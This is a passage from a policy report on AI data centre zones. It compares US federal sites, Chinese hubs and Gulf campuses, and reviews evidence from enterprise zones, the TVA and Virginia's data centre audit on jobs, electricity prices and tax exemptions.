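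- Physical exposure: a data centre in an unstable region may come under attack, whatever the host has promised.

Licence conditions can reduce the risk of theft by requiring better security. They do less about jurisdiction, because a contract with G42 can't override an Emirati law, though an agreement between the two governments might limit how that law is used. Licence conditions also can't prevent drone attacks. Brookings notes that reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not withstand a long campaign of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply.

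A Gulf state with an American-equipped data centre can threaten to restrict access to it, but it also depends on the United States for repairs, software and the next generation of chips. This makes the dependency more complicated than in Brookings's comparison with Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. Whether the host or Washington has more leverage would depend on how much spare capacity American firms had at home. A developer could probably manage without the Gulf if 2% of its compute were there, but it couldn't if the share were 40% and included the only cluster large enough for the next training run.

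The case for building abroad rests largely on obstacles at home. Brookings lists slow grid connections, permits, shortages of equipment and skilled labour, and growing local opposition, which has led some counties to ban new data centres. Gulf states offer cheap energy, lighter siting rules and money from their sovereign wealth funds. Data centres in the region can also respond faster to local users.

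Brookings acknowledges, however, that the United States is already among the fastest countries at getting power to data centres, and that American developers are building private power plants faster than developers in most other large economies. This weakens the argument about speed. The argument about capital may be stronger, because Gulf funds can pay for more data centres overall, although they could also invest in American ones.

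The paper begins a nine-month project funded by Google's philanthropic arm and doesn't estimate how likely or damaging any of the four dangers is. It concludes that governments should decide which kinds of work can go to which countries and on what terms. Judging by the March strikes and RAND's security levels, ordinary inference for local customers seems a reasonable use of a Gulf campus. Training a developer's most capable model there would combine all four dangers. Answering queries with a frontier model falls between these two cases and is harder to judge, because it requires a copy of the model's weights on site.

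### What the comparison can show

The three programmes differ too much for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of designation. China's hubs cover whole regions, while an American site may be a few hundred acres of a military base. Gulf campuses depend on foreign chips and state funding. If Chinese data centres stand idle and an American parcel stays empty, the difference could come from the political system, the supply of chips or the price of electricity rather than from designation.

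Comparisons within each country would be more informative. Researchers could follow the 12 federal sites that missed the Department of Energy's July 2025 shortlist, although Portsmouth's success shows that the department hadn't ruled them out. In China, they could compare chip use in the ten clusters with chip use at similar data centres elsewhere in the same provinces. In the Gulf, they could check whether buildings outside the large campuses received chips on the same terms, which would separate the effects of the licence and the site.

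The cases are better evidence about how governments can impose obligations. The known security conditions in the Gulf came from Washington's control over chips, and it could attach the same conditions to any building that needs those chips, inside a zone or not. American agencies could similarly write conditions into their leases, most of which they have not yet signed.

| | US federal sites | China's hubs | Gulf campuses |
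|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the site | Federal agencies | Central planners, then local governments and firms | Host governments |
| Who owns and runs it | Private tenants on government land | State telecom firms, technology companies and local governments | State-backed firms, with American operators at some sites |
| Known conditions | Permits, own power and land restoration; few published security terms | Targets for rack use and energy | US security and reporting duties tied to chips |
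| Who can inspect | The agency as landlord; auditors if it is also a customer | Chinese authorities | Host authorities; US officials where licence terms allow |
| What has been built | No finished AI data centre known at the Energy Department's sites | Over 1.95 million racks by 2024 | First phase under way in Abu Dhabi |
| Known results | Strong interest at some sites, no bids at Arnold | About 63% of racks in use; reports of many idle chips | Too early to judge; layout under review after the strikes |

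## Earlier enterprise zones and regional programmes: controlled comparisons

Governments offered firms tax breaks, grants and cheap power in chosen areas long before there were AI data centres. Economists have compared many of those areas with similar ones that got no help, and measured the differences in jobs, wages, investment and productivity. None of these studies measured the security of a technology or how well public bodies could oversee it, so they are relevant only to the economic questions about AI zones. They are a loose guide even to those questions, because most of the programmes were meant for factories and offices, which employ far more people per pound invested than data centres do.

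### What a job count leaves out

Suppose a government spends £30 million on a zone and the zone reports 1,000 jobs. That looks like £30,000 a job.

- If half the jobs would have come anyway, 500 are additional.
- If 40% of those 500 moved from nearby, 200 are displaced and 300 are new.
- The government has therefore paid £30 million ÷ 300 = £100,000 for each new job.

The zone's managers could fairly count all 500 jobs, since the ones that moved are new to the zone, giving a cost of £60,000 per job. A regional or national government should count 300, giving a cost of £100,000 per job. The yearly cost also depends on how long the jobs last. At £100,000 per job, it is £10,000 if the job lasts ten years and £50,000 if it lasts two.

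The assumption that half the jobs are additional may be generous. In 2018 the economist Timothy Bartik reviewed the American evidence and estimated that typical state and local incentives decide a firm's choice of location in 2% to 25% of cases. With the same 40% displacement, the zone in the example would have 150 new jobs at a cost of £200,000 each if the share were 25%, and 12 at £2.5 million each if it were 2%.

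Bartik's range is wide because researchers can rarely observe what a firm would have done without the incentive, and firms that want the incentive have reason to call it decisive. Bigger incentives presumably sway more firms. An offer of electricity several years early might well matter more to a data centre developer than an ordinary tax break does to a factory.

### Finding a fair comparison

Most studies take the growth in a zone and subtract the growth in a comparison area over the same years. If jobs in the zone rise from 1,000 to 1,300 while jobs in a similar area rise from 1,000 to 1,200, the estimated effect is 100 jobs rather than 300. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the choice of comparison area, and economists have used four main kinds.

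| Comparison | Why it may be fair | What can bias it |
|---|---|---|
| Areas that applied and lost, or became zones later | Their governments also wanted a zone and thought they qualified | Officials may have chosen the areas with the best prospects, or the worst; losing areas may get other help |
| Land just outside the boundary | It shares the zone's roads, workers and customers | Firms may move across the line, or the zone's benefits may spill over it |
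| Runner-up sites for a large plant | The firm itself thought them nearly as good | The winner may have had better prospects, or paid for the plant by cutting other spending |
| Areas that gain or lose eligibility when a formula changes | The change comes from outside the area | Other policies may use the same formula |

Displacement distorts comparisons across a zone's boundary more than it distorts other comparisons. Suppose that without a zone there would be 1,200 jobs on each side of the boundary, and that the zone attracts 100 jobs from the other side. The zone now has 1,300 jobs and its neighbour has 1,100, so the comparison shows an effect of 200 jobs, although the two areas together have gained none.

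The choice of comparison can reverse a result. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010) examined whether 47 openings of large American factories made existing plants in the same county more productive, meaning that those plants produced more from the same labour, equipment and materials. A trade magazine for corporate property managers had reported which county won each factory and which one or two counties narrowly lost.

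Productivity had followed similar trends in the winning and losing counties for seven years before the openings. Afterwards it levelled off in the winning counties and kept falling in the losing ones, and after five years the winning counties were 12% ahead. Greenstone and colleagues then tried a cruder method that used randomly chosen openings in the same years and industries, without the runner-up counties. Those estimates suggested that a new factory reduced its neighbours' productivity by 3% to 5%.

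A simple before-and-after comparison would also have missed the gain, because productivity in the winning counties barely changed. For AI zones, such a comparison would probably overstate the effect, because data centre capacity is growing fast almost everywhere.

### Jobs created by tax credits and grants

Some of the best evidence in favour of zones comes from six poor areas in large American cities. The federal government made them Empowerment Zones in the 1990s and offered each one up to $100 million in grants. Firms could also claim a tax credit of up to 20% of the first $15,000 they paid each year to any employee who lived and worked in the zone. The credit was worth up to $3,000 a worker each year, in places where the average worker had earned about $16,000 in 1990.

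Busso, Gregory and Kline (2013), in *Assessing the Incidence and Efficiency of a Prominent Place Based Policy*, compared these zones with neighbourhoods that other cities had nominated unsuccessfully or that joined the programme later. They gave the most weight to those that had been most similar to the zones beforehand.

- Jobs in the zones grew 12% to 21% more than in the comparison neighbourhoods.
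- Weekly wages rose 8% to 13% more for residents who worked in their own zone.
- Rents and population hardly changed, so landlords and newcomers don't seem to have captured the gain.

The simplest comparison of business records gave the 12% estimate, which rose to 21% after Busso and colleagues adjusted for differences between the areas. It rose because the government had apparently chosen neighbourhoods that were already declining. The same adjustment would have lowered the estimate if it had chosen improving ones.

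Busso and colleagues also tested "placebo" zones, which were similar neighbourhoods in the same counties that had never received help. These showed no significant gain, which makes it less likely that a citywide boom explains the results.

The study is limited by its small sample of six zones, which were in much bigger cities than most of the comparison areas. Many of the losing cities still received $3 million each, which may have slightly narrowed the measured gap. Owners reported that their homes had gained nearly a third in value relative to the comparison areas, but the gain was much smaller among recent buyers, who had a better idea of the market.

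The wage gains went to people who both lived and worked in the zones, only about a tenth of those who worked there. The study found no clear wage gain for commuters.

A later American programme, Opportunity Zones, has done less for residents. Since 2017 it has given investors capital gains tax relief for investing in designated areas. Matthew Freedman, Shantanu Khanna and David Neumark used confidential census data to compare residents of the zones with those of similar areas. They found modest effects, if any, on employment, earnings and poverty. These were early results, and buildings take time to fill, but there is little reason to expect larger effects because investors can qualify without creating local jobs.

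Good Jobs First, which campaigns for disclosure of business subsidies, says in *Shrinking Opportunity Zones* that the public can't see who invests, how much tax they save or whether residents benefit. Without such records, researchers can compare areas but can't easily link a tax break to a building or a job.

### British regional aid and enterprise zones

Firms had to apply for British regional aid, which went to particular projects. *Some causal effects of an industrial policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) uses changes in the European rules that decided which areas could receive investment subsidies and how large the subsidies could be. Because the rules covered all of Europe, an area could gain or lose eligibility for reasons that had little to do with its own recent economic performance.

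"Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy" (Criscuolo et al., 2019), a study of investment subsidies in Great Britain, found that raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points, for example from 20% to 30% of an investment, increased manufacturing employment by 10% and reduced unemployment. The employment gains came entirely from small firms, while large firms took the money without expanding.

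In the Empowerment Zones, the employment gains among existing businesses seem to have come instead from the larger ones, but the two studies define size differently. Busso and colleagues counted an establishment as large if it had six or more employees, so many of their large businesses would have counted as small in Britain. Very small American businesses also often had too little taxable profit to use a tax credit, whereas a grant is worth the same whether or not a firm makes a profit.

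What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, thinks the terms of the aid help explain its success. Firms had to pay 65% of a project's cost and show in advance how it would create jobs. They also had to sell mainly to national or international markets. A subsidised bakery may just take customers from the bakery next door, which is less likely with a firm that exports machine parts. According to What Works Growth, this aid did better than some British schemes that selected areas but were less selective about firms.

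Enterprise zones were one of Britain's less selective policies. An official evaluation of the 1980s zones counted about 126,000 jobs in them and judged around 58,000 (46%) to be additional. That share is close to the half assumed in the worked example, though the evaluation relied heavily on what firms reported.

England set up new enterprise zones in the 2010s, with relief from business rates and simpler planning. The Treasury had expected them to gain 54,000 jobs by 2015, but the think tank Centre for Cities reported in 2019 that they had gained about 13,500 by 2017. At least a third of these had moved from elsewhere, which leaves at most 9,000, a sixth of the forecast. Some of those would presumably have come without the zones.

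Some supporters of zones would respond by asking for more in return for the tax relief. *Squeezing the zones to the max*, an opinion article from Britain's Centre for Local Economic Strategies (CLES), suggests that councils could make the relief depend on local hiring, a real living wage or open accounts. It does not estimate how firms would react. Regional aid shows that a programme can impose conditions and still increase employment, at least where firms want the money enough to accept them.

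### Gains at other places' expense

A zone can help its own area without making the country as a whole better off. Few studies measure the national effect, because researchers have no similar country without the zone to use as a comparison. They have to model how workers and firms move, and their results depend partly on the model's assumptions.

The most ambitious controlled comparison concerns the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that President Roosevelt created in 1933 to modernise one of the poorest regions of the United States. It built hydroelectric dams, roads and a 650-mile canal in an area of 163 counties. The federal subsidy peaked in the early 1950s, when it was worth about 10% of a typical household's income. Congress required the power system to fund itself from 1959, and the subsidy soon became negligible.

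Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, compared the Tennessee Valley Authority's region with regions where Congress had considered similar authorities but never approved them. They also compared it with the rest of the South and the rest of the country.

- From 1940 to 1960, while the subsidies were large, employment in farming and in manufacturing each grew about 10 to 12 percentage points more per decade than in the comparison areas.
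- From 1960 to 2000, the gains in farming disappeared, but manufacturing employment continued to grow faster than elsewhere.

Over the whole period, manufacturing employment grew by five to six percentage points more per decade, which compounds to around 40% over six decades. More than half of the gain came while the subsidies were large, and the rest came in the four decades after they had shrunk to almost nothing. Kline and Moretti think the later growth was most likely due to agglomeration, meaning that once enough factories were in the valley, they attracted others.

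This could reasonably be seen as a success for the valley, but the firms that moved towards it left other places, where the remaining factories then had fewer others nearby. Kline and Moretti estimate that extra density raises productivity equally strongly wherever it occurs, so losses in the rest of the country fully offset the valley's agglomeration gains.

The national benefit came from the infrastructure itself, which raised American manufacturing productivity by about 0.3%. Kline and Moretti estimate the programme's long-run benefits at $23.8 billion and its costs at $17.3 billion, or $1.38 in benefits for every dollar spent. They warn that this return depended on conditions in the 1930s, when the valley lacked much of what a modern economy needs.

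Busso and colleagues estimated a different kind of waste in the Empowerment Zones. A wage subsidy may lead people to take jobs in the zone that they wouldn't otherwise have thought worthwhile, and the subsidy then costs taxpayers more than others gain from it. They put this loss at about 13% of the tax credits, or 48% under much less favourable assumptions. The loss is modest because few people moved to benefit from the programme. Busso and colleagues also estimated that workers from the zones' neighbourhoods gained around $296 million a year in wages, with a wide margin of error.

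China's special economic zones seem to have brought in much more new activity. *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones* (Wang, 2013) compared cities that received a zone early with cities that received one later. Foreign investment rose by more than relocation could explain, and it didn't crowd out domestic investment. Wages rose by more than the local cost of living. Later zones did less well, perhaps because the best locations were taken or because firms could already find a zone elsewhere.

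*Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies* (Lu, Wang and Zhu, 2019) found higher investment, employment, output, productivity and wages in China's zones, and estimated a net benefit of about $15.6 billion over three years. New firms accounted for more of the gains than existing firms. An earlier draft, *Do Place-Based Policies Work?* (Lu, Wang and Zhu, 2015), describes pairing areas on either side of zone boundaries, using two national censuses of firms. That method can overstate the benefit if new firms would otherwise have opened just outside the zones. Wang's evidence on foreign investment makes it less likely that relocation explains all of the gains.

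Britain and the United States shouldn't expect the same result. In a later policy brief, *Do Place-Based Policies Work?*, Wang argues that the Chinese zones succeeded partly because institutions and markets elsewhere in the country were poor, so the zones offered foreign firms an easier place to do business. In developed economies, she says, zones tend to move more activity around than they create. Data centre developers in rich countries do face bad rules and long queues, particularly for power and permits, so a zone could still help by removing them. But a government could also fix these problems across the whole country, so that developers could benefit without moving.

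### Benefits for neighbouring firms

The study of American factory openings is the most relevant evidence on whether a large data centre would attract other technology firms and make them more productive, as supporters of AI zones often expect. The average estimated productivity gain for other plants in the county was 12%, but results varied widely. Greenstone and colleagues could report separate results for 45 of the 47 cases. The estimate was positive in 27, and statistically significant in 13 of those. It was negative in 18, meaning that the county's other plants fell behind, and significant in nine of those.

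The gains depended on what neighbouring plants had in common with the new factory. Under a simpler model that measures the average change after an opening, productivity rose by 17% in plants from the same broad industry. In all other plants it rose by about 3%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The gains were also larger where workers often moved between a plant's industry and the new factory's, or where the two industries used similar technology. There was little sign that supplying the new factory, or buying from it, made a difference.

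Ten openings in retail and wholesale trade, such as large warehouses, showed no clear gain. The estimates ranged from a 2% loss to a 5% gain, depending on the model, and were imprecise because there were only ten cases.

A new employer also competes with its neighbours for staff. Labour costs rose for every firm in the winning counties after the openings. Firms in unrelated industries had not become more productive, so some of them were probably worse off.

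More recent evidence is less encouraging. In 2020 Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar used the same winner and runner-up method on a larger and newer set of subsidised projects. Employment in the winning firm's industry rose by roughly 1,500 jobs, about as many as the average project had promised, but they found no strong evidence of growth in the wider county economy.

In 2004 China closed many of its development zones at once, which allowed researchers to study what firms lose when a zone ends. Chen, Lu and colleagues found in *Spatial Misallocation* that the closures reduced firms' productivity by 6.5% on average. The loss was 9.6% within 500 km of the country's three major seaports, but there was no significant effect further away, which suggests that the remote zones had been doing little for their firms. Access to large markets and links with similar firms nearby explained much of the difference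 between locations.

### What data centres share with the successful cases

The programmes that did best had several things in common, and AI data centres share only some of them.

| What helped | Earlier evidence | Does an AI data centre have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public investment that many firms can use | The TVA's dams, roads and canal | Sometimes: a new grid line may serve others, but a reserved connection serves one site |
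| Firms that need help to expand | British regional aid, which worked only for small firms | Rarely: the main owners are among the world's largest companies |
| Support tied to employment | Empowerment Zone tax credits; British regional aid | No: a data centre has few permanent staff |
| Customers outside the area | A condition of British regional aid | Yes |
| Workers who move between local firms | American factory openings | Only a little, because there are so few workers |
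| A capital-intensive industry | China's special economic zones | Yes, though most of the capital is equipment made elsewhere |

Some results transfer badly to data centres, including those for the Empowerment Zones' wage credit. A data centre with 100 permanent staff could claim at most $300,000 a year, even if every one of them lived in the zone. The cluster of 100,000 H100s priced earlier costs about $1.1 billion a year over four years, so the credit would be less than 0.03% of that and wouldn't influence anyone's decision. A government that wants to attract data centres has to subsidise power, land or equipment, so most of its spending goes to things other than jobs.

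The result for capital-intensive firms in China may not apply to AI computing, even though few industries use as much capital per worker. Chinese factories with expensive machines bought materials, trained engineers and had local competitors who could learn from them. At the Paducah project in Kentucky, about 70% of the planned investment is for servers, chips and other equipment, and the supply chain for advanced chips is mostly in other countries. That spending counts towards the zone's investment total but brings the area little business.

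Britain's finding about large firms should worry a finance ministry most. Large manufacturers took the subsidies and did what they had already planned to do, and Amazon or Microsoft could easily do the same with discounted electricity. The comparison isn't exact, because those manufacturers mostly lacked reasons to expand rather than power. If a developer has the money and the chips but can't get a grid connection, offering one could change its plans where cash wouldn't. Priority for power is therefore likely to produce more investment that wouldn't have happened otherwise than a tax break for the same company.

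Priority grid connection may also cause more displacement, because moving a zone up the queue makes other projects wait. If a factory and a housing development are delayed for three years, the zone has displaced them just as it would have by attracting their tenants. Standard studies would probably miss this because they compare similar sites, which would exclude a housing development in the next county. Building new generation and power lines avoids the problem, and is also the part of the offer that most resembles the TVA.

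The TVA has limits as a comparison for building power plants for AI. The authority sold most of its electricity at reduced rates to towns and cooperatives throughout the valley, while in a zone one tenant may use nearly all of the supply. Kline and Moretti also mention an earlier study by Carl Kitchens, which found that TVA electricity contracts had only a limited effect on manufacturing. Kitchens compared counties within the same state, so his result doesn't rule out a benefit to the valley as a whole, but it suggests that the roads, the canal and the rest of the programme may have mattered as much as the power.

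Data centres meet the condition that firms should sell outside the area, so a site in Lanarkshire or Ohio won't take many customers from local businesses. But it may replace a data centre that the same company would have built elsewhere in the country, in which case the national gain is small.

The evidence on benefits to neighbouring firms is the least favourable. The factories in the American study passed on their advantages mainly to plants that shared their workers and technology. A data centre with 40 or 100 permanent staff has few experienced workers who could move to other firms, and its most valuable technology stays on site or in a company office elsewhere, such as San Francisco. Electricians and cooling engineers are the most likely exception, because other data centres need the same skills. A cluster could therefore make its own data centres more productive without doing much for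 the rest of the local economy. Research sites would be more likely to benefit other firms, since their staff might leave to join or start them.

### Applying the methods to AI zones

The same methods could one day show whether AI zones work, but there will be few zones to study. Busso and colleagues had only six zones, containing more than 200 neighbourhoods, and their estimates were still imprecise. Britain has five AI Growth Zones, and a single large campus could account for most of the activity in any one of them. If that campus opens two years late because its developer ran out of money, the zone will look like a failure for reasons unrelated to the policy. Someone who studied only two or three of the 45 cases in the factory study could have concluded that large plants help their neighbours, harm them or make no difference.

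Governments could improve the evidence at little cost by recording which other sites a developer considered. A zone agency could require this information, in confidence, before offering any help, and release it to researchers a few years later. Researchers could then compare each zone with the runner-up site, as Greenstone and colleagues did.

Developers would have an incentive to name a site abroad as their alternative, to make the subsidy look necessary. The agency should therefore ask for documents that predate the application, such as land options, requests to grid companies or board papers. If these show that the developer had already bought the land and applied for the power, the agency will have evidence, before it spends any money, that the project might have gone ahead without the subsidy.

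## Data centres and local economies: audits, employment studies and surveys

AI zones are still few, but many American counties already have data centres that economists can study. On average these counties have gained a modest number of jobs, and a few have gained a great deal of tax revenue. Researchers disagree about whether data centres have raised or lowered local electricity bills.

### Virginia's audit

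Northern Virginia has about 13% of the world's reported data centre capacity, more than any other market. The main official study of it is *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which evaluates state programmes for Virginia's legislature. JLARC's staff spent a year on the study and held more than 300 interviews, according to Fredericksburg Free Press' *JLARC data center report examines energy impact, sales tax exemption* (2024). They also commissioned a forecast of electricity demand, a model of the grid, and an analysis of whether data centres pay the costs they impose on the power system.

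JLARC estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia and adds $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy, mostly through construction. Company representatives said about 1,500 people work on a building at the busiest point of construction, which takes 12 to 18 months. Once open, a typical building of 250,000 square feet (about 23,000 square metres) has around 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors.

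Far fewer than 74,000 people work in the data centres themselves. Operators in the state's tax exemption scheme, which about 90% of the industry uses, reported 9,395 jobs in fiscal year 2025. Totals like JLARC's usually come from an input–output model, a method that *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains. These totals include jobs at the site, jobs at its suppliers, and jobs that arise when all these workers spend their wages.

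Hicks objects in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that such models count gross rather than net jobs, so they count an electrician's move from a hospital project to a data centre as a new job.

### Permanent jobs per billion dollars

The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) gives the latest state figures, which operators reported and nobody independently checked. Operators added 1,610 jobs and invested $48.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, or 33 jobs per billion dollars. The table compares this ratio with forecasts for the British projects described earlier. The North East row assumes that all the zone's direct jobs are at the £10 billion campus in Northumberland.

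| Project | Investment | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs | Permanent jobs per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia operators, fiscal year 2025 | $48.6 billion | Not given | 1,610 | 33 |
| North East England campus | £10 billion | 1,200 | 400 | 40 |
| Lanarkshire zone, full plan | £8.2 billion | 2,600 | 800, including AI jobs | 98 |
| DataVita's current expansion in Lanarkshire | £300 million | 600 | 100 | 333 |

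The ratio is low mainly because most of the money buys machines. About $33.2 billion of Virginia's total went to exempt equipment and software, and excluding that spending raises the ratio to about 105 jobs per billion dollars. Operators also replace their equipment roughly every five years, so they can spend billions on new chips without hiring anyone.

DataVita's ratio is ten times Virginia's, probably because its £300 million covers buildings and power while customers will pay for most of the chips. A high ratio may therefore reflect what a developer counted as investment rather than how many people it will employ.

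Construction employs more people than operation, but not for long. If the workforce on the typical building JLARC describes averages half its peak of 1,500, 15 months of construction provides about 940 worker-years of employment. The 50 permanent staff would take about 19 years to do as much work. A region keeps its construction jobs only while developers keep building, though a large cluster can sustain construction for many years. Union electricians told Virginia's legislators that the boom had raised their wages and spared them from travelling for work, according to Mountain Media News' *Workers, Speaker Scott criticize plan to axe data center tax exemption*.

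### What happens after a data centre opens

Developers tend to choose places that are already growing. An early version of one study, which appeared in Site Selection's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, found that simple comparisons therefore overstated the job gains threefold. Four teams have tried to correct for this:

- Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, compared places that got a large data centre with places where developers announced one and then cancelled it. They had data on about 1,500 facilities and 52 cancelled projects.
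- Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng compared changes in counties where a data centre opened with changes elsewhere. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* summarises their results.
- Hicks used a similar method on quarterly data for the 254 counties of Texas.
- Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, predicted each county's data centre growth from its distance to old fibre-optic hubs and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. They combined these with the growth of data centres abroad, which no American county could have caused.

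| Study | Employment | Pay | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county | No change | Up 2% to 5% |
| Georgia Tech | Up 3.5% | Up 5% | Not given |
| Hicks | No clear gain in the information sector; about 195 building jobs per opening | Not given | Not given |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Up 3.9% for each 2.7-fold rise in data centre revenue | Total wages up 5.9% for the same rise | Up |

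In a county with 100,000 jobs, a 3.5% rise is 3,500 jobs, many times the 100 to 200 that Bahar and Wright found. A data centre often employs fewer than 100 permanent staff, so nearly all of the 3,500 would have to come from construction, suppliers and local spending. Some may instead be jobs the county would have gained anyway, which Bahar and Wright's comparison should exclude more successfully.

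The cancelled projects aren't a perfect comparison either. The study overstates the effect of a data centre if developers cancelled because the local economy was weak, and understates it if they cancelled because prosperous residents objected. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give Brookings unrestricted donations, although Bahar and Wright say these had no influence, and their study found fewer jobs than the industry claims.

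Hicks disagrees with Bahar and Wright less than his conclusion suggests. His estimated gain of 153 data-processing jobs per opening is within their range but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. He thinks losses in telecommunications may cancel out such gains, partly because the same people now do similar work under a different industry code. Bahar and Wright found that telecommunications jobs rose by 43% over ten years, but only in counties with large sites run by cloud and AI companies, not in those with sites that rent space to remote tenants.

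A more serious weakness in the first version of Alvarez and colleagues' study is that counties with many graduates in 1980 had good prospects for reasons unrelated to data centres, so the estimated effects may reflect the general success of educated cities. When the researchers compared counties only with others in the same state, the effect on total employment fell from 3.9% to 2.6% and was no longer statistically significant. In a later version, they replaced the graduate measure with one based on terrain and access points to the fibre network. They still found gains in employment and total wages, along with higher house prices and more water use.

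The most important result for AI zones may be Yue and Zeng's finding that counties outside metropolitan areas gained no measurable employment or new businesses from data centres. Unemployment fell slightly there, but many specialised services came from outside the county. JLARC suggests that Virginia's poorer rural areas could compete for data centres used to train AI. A data centre would probably create the fewest jobs in these areas, so most of their benefit would have to come from tax revenue.

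### Electricity bills

Yue and Zeng found that electricity prices rose by about 5% after a data centre opened, in the places where they could measure the effect cleanly. Alvarez and colleagues also found a rise at first, but it almost disappeared when they compared counties within the same state. In the later version of their paper, prices still rise, but only after some years.

By contrast, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) found that data centres lowered residential electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, the power industry's research institute. The paper compares states by the length of highway planned for each in a 1947 national plan. Fibre-optic cables often follow these highways and data centres need fibre, so the plan helps predict where data centres were built, and recent electricity prices could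 not have influenced it.

The researchers estimate that electricity prices fell by about 0.4% for each 10% increase in data centre capacity. From 2019 to 2024 the effect was half as large. Because the highway plan never changes, they couldn't fully control for permanent differences between states. Large states got more highway, and some of them may have cheap power for other reasons, such as plentiful wind or gas. Simpler comparisons within states showed almost no effect.

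New demand can raise or lower electricity prices, because customers share the fixed costs of the grid. Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year, has fixed costs of $800 million and pays 4 cents per kWh for energy. It has to charge 12 cents per kWh to cover its costs. A data centre then adds 2 TWh of demand.

- If the existing grid can serve it, the utility spreads the $800 million over 12 TWh, and the price falls to 10.7 cents.
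- If the utility needs new lines and power plants that cost $300 million a year, the price rises to 13.2 cents.
- If the data centre closes after the utility has built them, the other customers pay 15 cents.

The break-even point in this example is $160 million a year of new fixed costs. Watten and colleagues think most of the country was below that point until 2024, but warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the effect. In the PJM grid region, which includes Virginia, power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. Bahar and Wright attribute nearly two-thirds of the increase to data centres. Spread evenly over the region's 65 million people, that share would be about $125 per person.

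JLARC's consultants found that Virginia's data centres were paying the full cost of their service in 2024, but its staff estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's power costs by 2040. The staff expected demand to double within ten years if the state could build enough to meet it, and thought meeting even half of the demand would be difficult.

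A state can reduce the risk to other customers by making data centres sign long contracts or pay a minimum bill whether or not they use the power. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued such commitments. Texas required most large projects to put up $50,000 per MW by July 2026 to join a planning study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a 1 GW site that is $50 million, about 0.1% of the site's estimated cost on IFP's figures. The payment may deter purely speculative projects, but it is far less than the cost of an unneeded power plant.

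### Tax revenue and exemptions

Virginia has exempted large data centres from sales tax on their equipment since 2010. The savings grew from $928 million in fiscal year 2023 to $1.94 billion in 2025, or about $207,000 for each job at the participating companies. The industry received 42% of the state's spending on business incentives over the past decade, according to WHRO (2024). Most of the 2023 savings went to Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to Henrico Citizen's *Legislative report development of data centers could triple energy demands if unconstrained*.

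Virginia's tax department estimates that investment from fiscal years 2024 and 2025 will bring in $5.3 billion in other taxes over five years. The exemptions on that investment were worth $3.2 billion. The state loses sales tax only on equipment that would have come without the exemption, so the net effect on revenue depends on how much of the investment the exemption attracted.

- If it attracted 90%, the state and its localities gain $4.8 billion in other taxes and lose $0.3 billion in sales tax, a net gain of $4.5 billion.
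- If it attracted 25%, they gain $1.3 billion and lose $2.4 billion, a net loss of $1.1 billion.
- They break even at about 38%.

The department uses JLARC's 2019 estimate of 90%, but reports a gain of only $1.3 billion because it also subtracts the full value of the exemption. The 25% figure is the top of Bartik's range for ordinary incentives. Bahar and Wright's evidence suggests a low share for the biggest companies, since incentives were only about 2% of construction investment in the counties where those companies built. Virginia's 90% could still be right if rival states offer the same exemption, but then much of the investment would otherwise have gone to those states and would not be new to the country.

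All three results are probably too favourable. The department assumes that data centres might close without the exemption, so it counts tax from existing jobs as part of the return. It also leaves out local incentives and the cost of public services.

Localities receive $3.6 billion of the estimated revenue, mostly from property taxes, while the state receives $1.7 billion. If the state bore the whole cost of the exemption, the exemption would have to attract about 65% of the investment for the state to break even. A county can therefore have good reason to welcome a data centre that loses money for the state.

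In the five Virginia localities with mature markets, data centres provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. Loudoun County collected $733 million in property tax from them in 2024, a third of its property tax total, according to *How do data centers benefit the state’s economy?*, a pro-industry handout to Minnesota legislators.

That much money can pay for schools or lower other taxes, but it also makes the budget depend on one industry's purchases. Suppose a county gets 31% of its revenue from data centres, half of it from tax on equipment. If companies keep their chips for longer and the taxable value of the equipment falls by 40%, the county loses about 6% of its budget. More companies are now replacing their equipment less often. The county could save part of the revenue or spend it on one-off projects instead of permanent commitments.

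Virginia's Senate voted in 2026 to end the exemption in January 2027, eight years early, while the House wanted to keep it with new environmental conditions. Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Deadlocked on Data Center Tax Incentive* (2026) reports that the dispute stalled the state budget for weeks. In a June compromise, lawmakers kept the exemption and agreed to tax data centres' electricity use at 1.1 cents per kWh. Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, calls this the first such statewide tax in the United States.

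Legislators expect the tax to raise $600 million a year, according to WTOP News' *Virginia General Assembly approves budget days before potential partial government shutdown* (2026). That is about 31% of the exemption's value in 2025. A 1 GW site at full load would pay about $96 million a year. The industry's trade group said the state was breaking its commitments and would lose investment, and Senator David Suetterlein complained that the largest companies would still pay no sales tax on their equipment, according to WSLS's *Virginia lawmakers pass budget despite data center controversies* (2026).

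### Opposition and the pause in Texas

Roughly 70% of Americans oppose a data centre in their area, according to a 2026 Gallup survey that Watten and colleagues cite. The figure doesn't show whether people would accept data centres in a zone somewhere else, and most Americans would live outside the zones under a policy of concentration.

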